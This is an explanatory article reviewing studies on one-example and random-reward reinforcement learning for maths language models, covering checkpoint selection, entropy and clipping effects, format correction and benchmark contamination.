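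In the top-ranked problem, the pressure on a sail is proportional to its area and to the cube of the wind speed. The pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds at 8 miles per hour, and the task is to find the speed at which the pressure on 4 square feet is 32 pounds. The constant of proportionality is 1/256, so the speed is $\sqrt[3]{2048}$, or about 12.70 miles per hour, but the dataset gives the answer as 12.8. The untrained model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%, so training at first penalised most of the correct solutions. With a 6.3% success rate, a group of eight answers has about a 40% chance of containing at least one that earns a reward, which is enough to start the learning.

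The headline scores come from training on a different problem, ranked 13th. The task is to find the value of $m$ for which the line $mx+y-1=0$ cuts off a chord of length 4 from a circle, given three points on the circle. The answer is 4/3, which the model found in 21.9% of attempts before this training. Training on the wind problem gave slightly lower scores, with 72.8% on MATH-500 and an average of 35.0%.

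### Fourteen problems, six models

Wang and colleagues trained models on 14 problems, one at a time, from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. The best checkpoint of each run scores between 45.0% and 74.4% on MATH-500, with a median of 67.1%. The best checkpoint of the 1,209-problem run scores 75.2%, about eight points above that median. Only the circle and wind problems come within two points of the 1,209-problem run.

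The ranking predicted these differences poorly. Training on the last-ranked problem gave a score of 72.2%, while training on the fourth-ranked gave 65.6%. The two lowest scores came from problems on which the model almost never earned a reward, one because its label is wrong and one because it is too hard. Training on these problems still raised the MATH-500 score by 18 and 9 points.

The training problem's subject was also a poor guide to which subjects would improve. Training on the circle problem raised scores in all seven MATH-500 subjects, from algebra to probability. The model scored 66.1% on number theory after training on one number-theory problem, but 82.3% after training on one precalculus problem. The gains therefore came mostly from something other than knowledge of the training problem's topic.

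The results on other models were less even. The table gives the six-benchmark average, in percent.

| Model | Untrained | Wind problem only | 16 problems | 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6 | 35.0 | – | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4 | 44.3 | 47.9 | 49.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | – | 38.2 |
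| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | – | 19.8 |

The three largest gains are all on Qwen base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, Alibaba's own instruction-trained version of the main model, scores 35.6% before any one-example training, practically the same as the base model after training on the circle problem.

On Llama, the gain was small and unstable. The average rose 1.5 points after training on the wind problem and 3.5 after training on the wind and circle problems together, but scores on both AIME exams fell in both runs. Nearly all the Llama runs began to get worse before step 200, so about ten checkpoints were serious candidates. If those ten were equally good, picking the best would add as much as 0.8 points from decoding noise on the three small exams alone.

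DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B learned to reason by imitating long solutions from a larger model. When trained on one problem, it got worse after about 100 steps, while the runs with four and 16 problems kept improving for longer. Wang and colleagues report a starting score of 20.0% on AIME 2024, which looks low because Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 28.7% for the same model.

### Rising test scores after training accuracy peaks

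The model's training accuracy on the single problem approached 100% within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising. The six-benchmark average rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 with the wind problem, and 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 with the circle problem. Wang and colleagues call this *post-saturation generalization*.

The model keeps learning at this stage even though GRPO's main term vanishes when all eight answers in a group are right. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the entropy term, the small part of the training objective that rewards varied output. It keeps the answers varied enough that the model still makes an occasional mistake. When one answer in eight is wrong, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and the seven right ones get +0.38 each, so a rare mistake produces a strong correction. The measured size of the main term stayed above zero after step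 100, as expected if this explanation is right. Without the entropy term, test scores improved little after about step 150. Adding it raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling at a higher temperature during training added another 0.8.

The model eventually overfit its training problem. At step 1,860, its answers to the wind problem mixed the correct calculation with nonsense in several languages. Its answers to test questions were still readable, and it scored 74% on MATH-500. Overfitting to a training problem can be severe and obvious without hurting the test score. Adaptive overfitting to a test set is harder to see because it raises the score.

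The size of the late improvement is less certain than its existence. Both intervals end at the checkpoint with the highest test average, so the rises look larger than they would at a typical late checkpoint. The intervals also start at different steps, although both training problems saturated before step 100. The 9.9-point rise implies that the model trained on the circle problem averaged only 25.8% at step 500, so part of that rise may be recovery from a dip.

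### Where Wang and colleagues used test scores

Checkpoint selection is the most direct use of the benchmarks. The main model's headline scores come from the checkpoint with the highest six-benchmark average, out of up to 100. The 7B Qwen model and Llama had up to 50 checkpoints per run, and the distilled model had up to 60. Wang and colleagues used only MATH-500 and AIME 2024 for the comparison of the 14 problems and for the ablations, in which they removed parts of the method one at a time. They chose the best checkpoint for each of these two benchmarks separately, so a single table row can combine scores from two different checkpoints.

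Test scores also influenced the choice of problem. The wind problem ranked first, but Wang and colleagues singled out the circle problem after seeing how well training on it improved benchmark scores. They also used test results to stop failing runs early and to compare settings for the entropy term and the temperature.

Choosing the best of 100 checkpoints cannot explain most of the reported gains, which are 37.6 points on MATH-500 and 18.1 points on the six-benchmark average. A MATH-500 score near 73.6% has a standard error of 2.0 points. If the checkpoints were all equally good and their scores varied independently, the best of 100 would score about 2.5 standard errors, or five points, above the mean. The same calculation for the six-benchmark average also gives about five points. Both estimates are generous upper bounds, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model.

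The circle problem's best checkpoint was the last of the run, at step 2,000, so a researcher who had committed in advance to reporting the final model would have published the same headline average of 35.7%.

The comparison between one, two and 1,209 problems is far less robust. Wang and colleagues also list each run's best score on each benchmark separately, so readers can compare the same runs under both rules. The last column below averages those best scores.

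| Training set | MATH-500 at the best-average checkpoint | Best MATH-500 score in the run | Best six-benchmark average | Average of six separate bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind problem | 72.8 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 36.6 |
| Circle problem | 73.6 | 74.4 | 35.7 | 36.4 |
| Both problems | 74.8 | 76.0 | 36.6 | 37.8 |
| All 1,209 problems | 73.6 | 75.2 | 35.9 | 38.0 |

Changing the checkpoint-selection rule moves the MATH-500 scores by 0.8 to 1.6 points and the averages by 0.7 to 2.1. The circle problem ties with the large dataset on MATH-500 under one rule and trails by 0.8 points under the other. Training on the circle and wind problems together beats the large dataset by 0.7 points on the single-checkpoint average, but falls slightly behind when the best checkpoint is chosen separately for each benchmark. The order of the wind and circle problems also reverses, so none of these rankings is reliable.

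The two-problem run's lead on MATH-500, 74.8% against 73.6%, could also easily be chance, since it is only six questions out of 500. If two equally good models disagree on $d$ questions, chance typically moves the difference by $\sqrt{d}$ questions. Six questions would be at least two standard errors only if the models disagreed on nine or fewer, and models trained on different data probably disagree on dozens. Wang and colleagues don't report how much scores vary across training seeds. The closest thing to a repeated run is the wind problem, whose best MATH-500 score is 74.0% in one table and 74.8% in another for what appears to be the same setup.

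Calling the result a tie makes the claim harder to support, because noise can hide a real gap. If training on 1,209 problems were truly two points better than training on one, a comparison this noisy would quite often show a tie, and reporting the best of 14 single problems makes a tie even more likely. Wang and colleagues have good evidence that training on one well-chosen problem produces most of the improvement from the large dataset, but not that it produces all of it.

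Wang and colleagues also ran the selected models on one test that they had not used to choose the checkpoint, a collection of multiple-choice science questions called ARC. On the easier part, with about 2,400 questions, the model trained on the circle problem scored 55.8%, against 48.0% for the untrained model and 42.2% for the model trained on 1,209 problems. On the harder part, with about 1,200 questions, the scores were 33.4%, 30.2% and 29.9%, in the same order. The gain on the easier part is several times its standard error, so some of the benefit extends beyond the six maths benchmarks.

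### A starting score that moves by itself

Every gain also depends on the starting score. Wang and colleagues used 36.0%, the score of the untrained model they had downloaded. But a copy of the same model that their training software saved before training began scored 39.6% on MATH-500 and 19.6% on average. They attribute the gap to numerical precision, since the software stores the parameters as 32-bit numbers while the download uses 16-bit numbers.

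The saved copy is arguably the fairer baseline because the trained checkpoints came from the same software. Using it reduces the MATH-500 gain from 37.6 to 34.0 points and the average gain from 18.1 to 16.1. A further run with every part of the training objective switched off supports this choice, as the model scored 39.8%. Wang and colleagues consider the difference slight, and it is small compared with the total gain. However, the two-point shift in the average is larger than any gap between the runs trained on one, two and 1,209 problems. Even the saved copy's 39.6% may be much too low, since Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 51.7% for the untrained model.

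### Splitting the gain

Wang and colleagues kept the wind problem but changed the objective and the label to find out which part of the method caused the improvement. Each score below comes from the best checkpoint for that exam.

| Training on the wind problem | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 6.7 |
| Entropy term alone, no reward | 63.4 | 8.8 |
| Full objective, label 929725 | 64.4 | 9.6 |
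| Full objective, label 4 | 57.0 | 9.2 |
| Reward term alone, label 12.8 | 71.8 | 15.4 |
| Full objective, label 12.8 | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| Full objective, label 12.7 | 73.4 | 17.9 |

Training with the entropy term alone for about 20 steps raised the MATH-500 score by 27.4 points, 71% of the gain from the full method, even though the term contains no information about mathematics. If it acts alone for long enough, the output becomes random and the score falls to zero. The absurd label, 929725, had almost the same effect. No answer ever matched it, so the reward term had nothing to reinforce and most of the gain came from the entropy term.

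With the given label, the model scored between 71.8% and 74.8%. The reward accounts for 7 to 11 points of this, the margin over training with the entropy term alone or the absurd label. Correcting the label from 12.8 to 12.7 had no clear effect. The label 4 did worse than the absurd one, and Wang and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer is more harmful if the model can learn to produce it. Their second-ranked problem complicates this explanation, because training on it brought the MATH-500 score to 70.6% even though its label is wrong. The problem asks how many divisors 9,240 and 13,860 have in common, and the dataset gives 24 instead of the correct 48.

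On AIME 2024, almost all of the gain required a usable label. This evidence is weaker, because eight percentage points on that exam is fewer than three problems. The entropy-only run also collapsed early, so it had fewer checkpoints from which to pick a lucky score.

#### Format correction

More varied output may help so much because the Qwen maths models often get stuck repeating themselves at the end of an answer. Wang and colleagues found such repetition in about 40% of the 1.5B model's answers to MATH-500, 20% of the 7B model's and only 2% of Llama's. A repetitive answer may never reach a final result. The marking program looks for that result inside a LaTeX box command, and only 60% of the untrained 1.5B model's answers contained that command.

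Wang and colleagues tested this explanation with a *format reward*, which gives 1 whenever the program can extract a final answer, right or wrong. Training on the wind problem with this reward brought the MATH-500 score to 65.4% and the average to 29.2%. Training on all 1,209 problems with it brought them to 65.0% and 28.7%. In the published version of the paper, Wang and colleagues therefore attribute a gain of 8.6 points on MATH-500, and 7.0 on average, to the circle problem, beyond the gain from correcting format.

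These numbers are the most useful in the study because the format-reward runs and the ordinary runs share the same baseline, test questions and checkpoint rule. Subtracting one score from the other therefore cancels most of the inflation from those sources. The 8.6-point difference on MATH-500 amounts to 43 questions, which is too many to be chance, but it is less than a quarter of the 37.6-point headline gain.

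The order of events during training also points to format. These are scores from the run on the wind problem.

| Step | Answers with a boxed result (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6 | 36.0 |
| 20 | 83.6 | 53.8 |
| 60 | 97.4 | 69.8 |
| 500 | 96.6 | 70.4 |
| 1,300 | 96.6 | 72.2 |
| 1,860 | 94.2 | 74.0 |

By step 60, the model had made 89% of its eventual gain. The remaining 1,800 steps added 4.2 points, with no increase in the share of boxed answers. This slow rise is more likely than the fast one to reflect improved reasoning, though it ends at the checkpoint Wang and colleagues chose for its MATH-500 score.

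Format correction here involves more than boxing an answer the model had already given. Wang and colleagues used another language model, QwQ-32B, to check whether each response contained the right answer anywhere, boxed or not. By this check, 35.8% of responses were correct before training, close to the marking program's 36.0%. So the untrained model lost marks mostly because it produced no correct answer, and rarely because it put a correct answer in the wrong place.

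A rough calculation suggests that finishing more answers explains only part of the gain. If all of the untrained model's correct answers were boxed, about 60% of its boxed answers were correct. At that accuracy, raising the share of boxed answers to 97.4% would give a score of about 59%. The model scored 69.8% at step 60, so the answers it finished had also become more accurate. It may have become better at mathematics, or its unstable output may have gone wrong less often before the end.

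#### A worked example in the prompt

In-context learning provides some of the same benefit without any training. When Wang and colleagues put the wind problem and a model-written solution in the prompt before each test question, the 1.5B model rose to 59.0% on MATH-500 and 25.5% on average. The 7B model rose from 51.0% to 75.4% on MATH-500 and from 22.4% to 37.4% on average.

Training the 7B model on the same problem produced 79.2% and 40.2%. Putting one example in the prompt thus achieved 84% of the average gain from training, and the prompted model beat the trained one on Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025. The choice of example mattered a great deal, since the four standard examples in Qwen's evaluation software raised the 1.5B model's average only to 18.0% and lowered the 7B model's to 21.7%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who criticise the baselines in several papers of this kind,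 argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat few-shot prompting. One-example training beats few-shot prompting easily on the 1.5B model, but by less than three points on the 7B model.

Wang and colleagues also shortened the training problem to its last step, "Calculate $\sqrt[3]{2048}$", which is the step the untrained model most often got wrong. Training on this step alone produced an average of 30.0%, five points below training on the full wind problem and 1.3 points above training on 1,209 problems with the format reward. Wang and colleagues think the full problem leaves room for more varied solutions. They conclude that the base model already had the reasoning ability and that a single example was enough to elicit it.

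### Where one example fails

If one-example training mostly brings out existing ability, it should fail on tasks where there is little to bring out. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths and logic puzzles. They call the match between a model's abilities and a task's demands *model-task alignment*, and measure it before training by pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ tries. From $n$ sampled answers to a problem, of which $c$ are correct, they estimate this chance as

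$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A high value means that the model already produces good solutions from time to time, so reinforcement learning has something to make more frequent.

Wu and colleagues trained each model for 300 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They trained on a maths problem for the maths tests and on a logic puzzle for the logic tests. SynLogic contains 35 types of artificial puzzles, BBH contains varied multi-step reasoning tasks, and KOR-Bench tests reasoning that depends little on prior knowledge. The scores are percentages.

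| Model and test | Alignment | Untrained | One problem | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | strong | 40.8 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen, KOR-Bench Operation | strong | 27.2 | 69.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen, KOR-Bench Counterfactual | strong | 17.2 | 38.4 | 79.6 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | weak | 1.5 | 0.8 | 42.6 |
| Qwen, BBH | weak | 45.2 | 39.9 | 62.7 |
| Llama, KOR-Bench Operation | strong | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
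| Llama, MATH-500 | weak | 32.5 | 30.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama, SynLogic | weak | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

Qwen learned the SynLogic puzzles from a full training set but learned nothing useful about them from a single puzzle. Llama's maths score fell slightly after training on one problem and rose six points after training on the full set. Even for Qwen on maths, the favourable case, training on one problem gave a score 5.8 points lower than training on the full set. These results don't reproduce the tie that Wang and colleagues found between one problem and the full set, but this isn't an exact replication, because they used other Qwen models and trained for longer.

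The logic results in the table are hard to interpret because the model earned no rewards during training. Qwen never solved the selected puzzle, an equation with missing digits, so every advantage was zero throughout the run. Wu and colleagues saw almost no change in the model's entropy or answer length. The run therefore can't show whether one useful puzzle would have been enough. If the 42-point rise on KOR-Bench Operation comes from the same run, reward can't explain it, and there is a serious possibility that the starting score was too low.

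Wu and colleagues therefore tried two easier puzzles, one about sorting words in an altered alphabet and one about finding errors in a bracket-matching argument. Qwen initially solved the first in five of 16 attempts and the second in one of 16. Both Qwen and Llama soon learned the puzzles and improved on others of the same type, but not on other types. In the maths experiments, by contrast, training on a geometry problem helped with algebra and probability. Format correction could explain the difference, since finishing an answer and boxing the result helps in every branch of mathematics, while a method for sorting words doesn't help with matching brackets.

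Wu and colleagues give no cut-off value for their alignment measure, which makes it difficult to predict the outcome for a new task from the definition alone. They classify Qwen as weak on BBH, where it starts at 45.2%, and as strong on the Counterfactual part of KOR-Bench, where it starts at 17.2%. Both classifications can be right because pass@k can rank tasks differently from average accuracy.

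They also doubt that the variance ranking is worthwhile, because training on the selected maths problem gave 65.2% on MATH-500, while a random problem gave 58.7% and a random pair 63.0%. However, their selected problem was the one about common divisors, and their random one was a geometry problem that Wang and colleagues had also tried. Those two problems gave nearly identical averages in the original study, 33.5% and 33.7%, so comparing them is a weak test of the ranking. Wang and colleagues had a slightly better test on the 7B model, where training on the 16 top-ranked problems gave an average of 42.5% and training on 16 random ones gave 40.2%. That gap is also small enough for selection and training noise to matter.

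Contamination is another possible reason why Qwen does so well on maths. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest word for word in 21.2% of cases, and Llama did so in 3.8%. Wu and colleagues argue that one-example gains don't require leaked questions, because both models improved on KOR-Bench Operation, where neither could complete a single question. The unexplained rise in the Qwen run weakens that evidence. AIME 2025 is a cleaner check on the original result, since Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math months before the exam. Training on the wind problem raised the 1.5B model's score there from 4.6% to 7.1%, a gain of less than one problem out of 30.

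## Gains from random and wrong rewards

In the one-example experiments, most of the gain on MATH-500 remained even when the training label was the absurd number 929725, which raises doubts about the whole method. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in a training run of normal size in *Spurious Rewards*. In one version, they used a coin toss to decide which answers to reward, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500.

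A spurious reward has little, no or negative correlation with whether the answer is correct. If such a reward can add 21 points, a 20-point gain from another reward is weak evidence that the model learned anything from that reward.

### Five ways to reward the same model

Shao and colleagues trained on the DeepScaleR problems for 300 steps. At each step the model answered 64 problems 16 times each, and the software processed the 1,024 answers in eight successive updates. Only the reward rule differed between runs. None used the entropy term that produced much of the gain in one-example training. Before training, the model scored 49.4%.

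| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | it matches the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | it matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a boxed result of any kind | 13.8 |

An earlier release, which Chandak and colleagues quote, gave 24.6 points for incorrect labels and 16.4 for format.

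Picking a checkpoint that happened to score high can't explain these gains, because each figure is the score at the end of the run, smoothed over ten training steps. The gain from random rewards amounts to 107 more correct answers out of 500, about ten times the standard error of a single score.

Each incorrect label is a wrong answer that the model often gives. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these are close to the right answer, so training on them still reinforces mostly sound reasoning. An answer can match a label only if the marking program can read it, so wrong labels also reward correct formatting. Only the random reward carries no information, and its probability need not be 50%. When the chance of a reward was 0.1%, only about one of the 64 groups per step contained a reward and could teach the model anything, yet the score still eventually rose by 15 to 20 points. With the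 chance set to zero, the score did not change.

Which spurious reward produces the higher score depends on when training stops. At step 150, the model rewarded for format scored 71.4% and the model rewarded by coin toss scored 65.0%. By step 300, the coin-toss model had risen to 70.8% and the format model had fallen to 63.2%.

On AIME 2024, random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct labels. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, the substitutes for correct labels changed the score by only −0.4 to +4.5 points, while correct labels kept a clear advantage. Decoding noise alone can shift the difference between two avg@8 scores on 30 problems by three or four points, so the substitutes' results on AIME 2025 are compatible with no gain.

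The results were also much worse outside the Qwen family. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight more models. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with most of the rewards. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, which have public training data, stayed roughly flat under spurious rewards and improved clearly only with correct labels. Llama models gained little or got worse. The team's own one-example runs followed the same pattern.

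### Random reward as a control

A model trained on correct labels differs from an untrained one partly for reasons unrelated to the labels. During training, it writes hundreds of thousands of maths answers in the exam's prompt format, and the optimiser makes 2,400 updates, which reflect any biases the optimiser has. A run with random rewards shares all of this but has no information about which answers are right. It therefore serves as a placebo, and researchers should credit a method's gain to the reward only if the method beats this run.

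By this standard, the correct labels contributed 29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points, about a quarter of the headline gain. As in the earlier comparison with format rewards, any error in measuring the baseline cancels out in the subtraction. Much of the effect of leaked test questions should cancel too, but sampling noise doesn't, because it affects each score separately.

One-example training gained 26.0 points in the same comparison, 4.6 points (23 questions) more than training with coin-toss rewards. Two equally good models that disagree on 100 of the 500 questions would typically differ by ten questions by chance, so the lead is probably more than decoding noise, but a different training seed could easily remove it. The comparison also slightly disadvantages one-example training, because Shao and colleagues left out its entropy term. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, their one-example run reached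 54.8%, while Wang and colleagues' published checkpoint scored 71.2% on the same test.

The measured advantage of correct labels over random rewards depends on the length of the run. The model trained on correct labels was 13.2 points ahead of the one rewarded by coin toss at step 150 but only 7.7 ahead at step 300, because it had levelled off while the other model was still improving. A short control run therefore exaggerates what the labels contribute. A single control run is also unreliable, since in later experiments random rewards raised the score with some seeds and lowered it with others.

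### What changes in the Qwen model

In 65% of its answers to MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes a Python program and then generates the program's output itself, because it cannot run code. Shao and colleagues call this code reasoning. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Every spurious reward made code reasoning more common, and under random rewards it eventually appeared in 95.6% of answers.

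If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, raising the share of code from 65% to 95.6% would have lifted the score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, almost half of the gain from random rewards. This estimate is rough because the questions the model originally answered in words may be harder or easier than the others.

Prompting can also induce the habit without training. When Shao and colleagues made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the untrained model's score rose to 64.4%, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they withheld the reward from any answer that contained Python, the format reward stopped helping, but incorrect labels still produced their full gain on MATH-500, so training must change something besides the use of code. Rewarding answers only for not repeating themselves also raised the score. Putting a paragraph of meaningless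 placeholder Latin before the question brought the untrained model to 68.8%, within about two points of its score after 300 steps of training on random rewards.

All of this looks like elicitation, but it doesn't explain how a coin toss could favour code over words.

### Clipping

Under random rewards, right and wrong answers are equally likely to receive a positive advantage. If most of the model's answers are right, most of the rewarded answers will be right, but so will most of the penalised ones. The two effects cancel on average, so training should make the model drift in no consistent direction.

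Shao and colleagues trace the missing direction to clipping, GRPO's brake on large changes. Write $\rho$ for a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and $\nabla\rho$ for the change in parameters that would raise it. Averaged over coin tosses, the push on the token is

$$\mu\cdot\begin{cases}+\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho<1-\varepsilon\\ \;\;\,0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon\le\rho\le 1+\varepsilon\\ -\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho>1+\varepsilon\end{cases}$$

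where $\mu$ is a positive number that depends on the size of the advantages. Once a token has become more than 20% likelier, further rewards no longer push it up, but penalties still push it down. After a fall of more than 20%, the opposite happens.

Clipping limits increases in the probability of rare tokens but never of very common ones. A token at 2% hits the ceiling at 2.4%, while one at 85% would have to reach 102%, which is impossible. The model should therefore drift towards what it already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes Python.

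Oertell, Zhan and colleagues reproduced the drift without a language model. They used a two-armed bandit, a toy problem in which a program repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. Both machines paid equally well on average, but GRPO still came to favour the one it had been more likely to choose at the start. REINFORCE, the basic algorithm without clipping, did not develop this preference.

Suppose the program chooses machine A 90% of the time and machine B 10%, so the clipping limits for B are 8% and 12%. The first update shifts the log-odds of choosing B, the quantity the program adjusts, up or down by 0.22 with equal probability. B goes to 12.2% after a lucky batch and to 8.2% after an unlucky one. Only the increase crosses a limit, so clipping pushes back B's gains but not its losses. Over many batches, this bias makes the program choose B less often.

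The evidence from language models is less clear. Oertell and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with RLoo and REBEL, two algorithms designed to follow the true gradient, and its performance stayed flat, as theory predicts. With GRPO, performance rose substantially with one seed and fell substantially with another. These results support the idea that the algorithm matters, but they are hard to reconcile with a steady bias towards a useful habit, which should improve performance in every run.

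Shao and colleagues found consistent gains across seeds with clipping and no meaningful average gain without it. They switched clipping off in three ways. Two of them allowed only one update per batch, which kept $\rho$ at 1, but those runs also made an eighth as many updates and may have needed more training. The third removed clipping from the code. The resulting runs were erratic, but some reached high scores. Shao and colleagues offered clipping as a conjecture in the first version of the paper and left the exact mechanism to future work, but they present clipping as the explanation in the abstract of the February 2026 revision.

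By then it already had critics. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, derived an upper bound on how much clipping can alter the learning signal, and concluded that clipping doesn't teach the model anything useful by itself. What it does is lower the model's entropy, making the output more confident and less varied. A standard approximation gives the change in entropy after one update as

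$$\Delta\mathcal{H}\approx-\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log\pi(y),\,A(y)\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ and $A(y)$ its advantage. With random rewards the two are unrelated, so the formula predicts no change, yet the measured entropy falls. Chen and colleagues recover the fall by including clipping and the higher-order terms that the approximation leaves out.

Confidence alone doesn't raise a score, because a model can become confidently wrong. Shao and colleagues make a similar point when they say that clipping helps only if the model's dominant habits happen to work. The two sides disagree more sharply about which models benefit. Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models as well.

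Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. If six of a model's eight answers are right, rewards assigned by coin toss can mistakenly reinforce only two wrong answers, compared with six if only two are right. This is a good reason for a strong model not to get much worse, but a less satisfying explanation for why it gets better, because it doesn't identify the source of the improvement.

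The most direct evidence that clipping isn't necessary for these gains comes from Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They checked all 27,500 training steps in one set of 55 runs and never found a token outside the clipping limits. Fifteen of those runs used random rewards and groups of four answers, and five of the 15 gained more than ten points, including one that rose from 16.0% to 85.5%. None of the 15 random-reward runs with groups of eight gained more than ten points, and nobody has explained the difference.

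### Leaked test questions

Another possible explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which is by a different team from *Mirage or Method?*, applied the same word-for-word completion test to six benchmarks, using the first 60% of each question.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
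| AMC (83 problems) | 42.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions when given only the first 60% of each question, compared with 2.4% for Llama. In one case, given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", it supplied the missing condition that $2^{24}$ be a perfect $n$th power and correctly answered 7. This strongly suggests that the question was in its training data.

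The AIME results fit this pattern. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on the 2024 exam, part of which it could reproduce from memory, but hardly helped on the 2025 exam, which it could not reproduce. The leak alone doesn't show that training raises the score by retrieving the leaked questions.

To test that, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length, which they call RandomCalculation. A five-step example is

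$$45^2-\frac{94}{6}\Big/\left(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5}-35^3\right)+81^2$$

with the answer 8586.00036544592. No model can have memorised these. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on such problems. Correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model's arithmetic.

Wu and colleagues tested whether Qwen gains from random rewards because it is good at mathematics or because it recalls leaked answers. It should also gain on new problems if the first explanation is right, but not if the second is. Qwen did not gain on new problems, so they conclude that contamination is the main cause.

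MATH-500 and RandomCalculation differ in more than leakage. RandomCalculation problems have no words to interpret and no method to choose, and they require long decimal answers, so a habit that helps with competition problems might not help there. A third hypothesis is that the model adapts to the prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template lowers the untrained model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restores the score it had without the template.

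Contamination alone doesn't explain why the model, if it had memorised the answers, scored only 49.4% before training. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* by examining the internals of a Qwen2.5-Math-7B checkpoint that Shao and colleagues had trained on spurious rewards.

They first measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

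$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid \text{everything before } y_t)\Big)$$

During training with incorrect rewards, the correct answers to MATH-500 became more predictable to Qwen, but the full text of question and answer became less predictable. For Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. Yan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Qwen was learning a shortcut from question to stored answer at the expense of its general language ability.

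Next they copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and counted how many correct answers this restored. Copying the feed-forward blocks, which earlier researchers treated as the network's store of facts, restored more than copying the attention heads. Recovery stayed high up to layers 18 to 20 and dropped sharply at layer 21. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a memorised answer and that later layers adapt to it. Turning selected neurons in this circuit up or down raised or lowered the score on contaminated benchmarks.

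The intervention is good evidence that these neurons matter for the gain. It is weaker evidence that they retrieve memories, because Yan and colleagues treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question the model later got right because of cleaner formatting, more use of Python or luck would get the same label.

Yan and colleagues chose Minerva Math as one of their two main contaminated benchmarks because its score changed so much under spurious rewards. Yet in the completion test, Qwen could finish only 0.4% of its questions, about one in 272. Either the test misses some kinds of leakage, or a large gain can occur without leakage. On LiveMathBench, their clean control, the score rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute that gain to format and existing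 ability.

### The starting model

Mao and colleagues avoided leaked answers by generating 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates, 800 for training and 200 for testing. They used OLMo-2 7B, whose developers released checkpoints saved throughout its development, from pre-training on mostly web text to mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected material. The table shows mean gains after 500 steps, over four runs with correct rewards and eight with random ones.

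| OLMo-2 checkpoint | Score before (%) | Gain, correct rewards | Gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens into pre-training | 0.5 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| End of pre-training | 2.5 | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5 | +85.9 | +26.8 |
| 50 billion tokens into mid-training | 20.5 | +78.9 | −6.7 |

Memorised answers can't explain a gain of 26.8 points on new problems, but familiarity with this type of problem might, since the mid-training data included similar exercises.

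Mao and colleagues describe the checkpoints in terms of *reachability*, meaning how far a given kind of training can take a model from where it stands. For random rewards they define it as an average over training seeds $U$:

$$\Delta_{\text{rand}}(\theta_0)=\mathbb{E}_U\big[J(\text{model after random-reward training})\big]-J(\theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model and $J$ is its score. The rewards provably contain no information about which answers are right, because replacing the answer key while keeping the same coin tosses would leave every training step unchanged. Any gain must therefore come from the model's own abilities and the text of the prompts.

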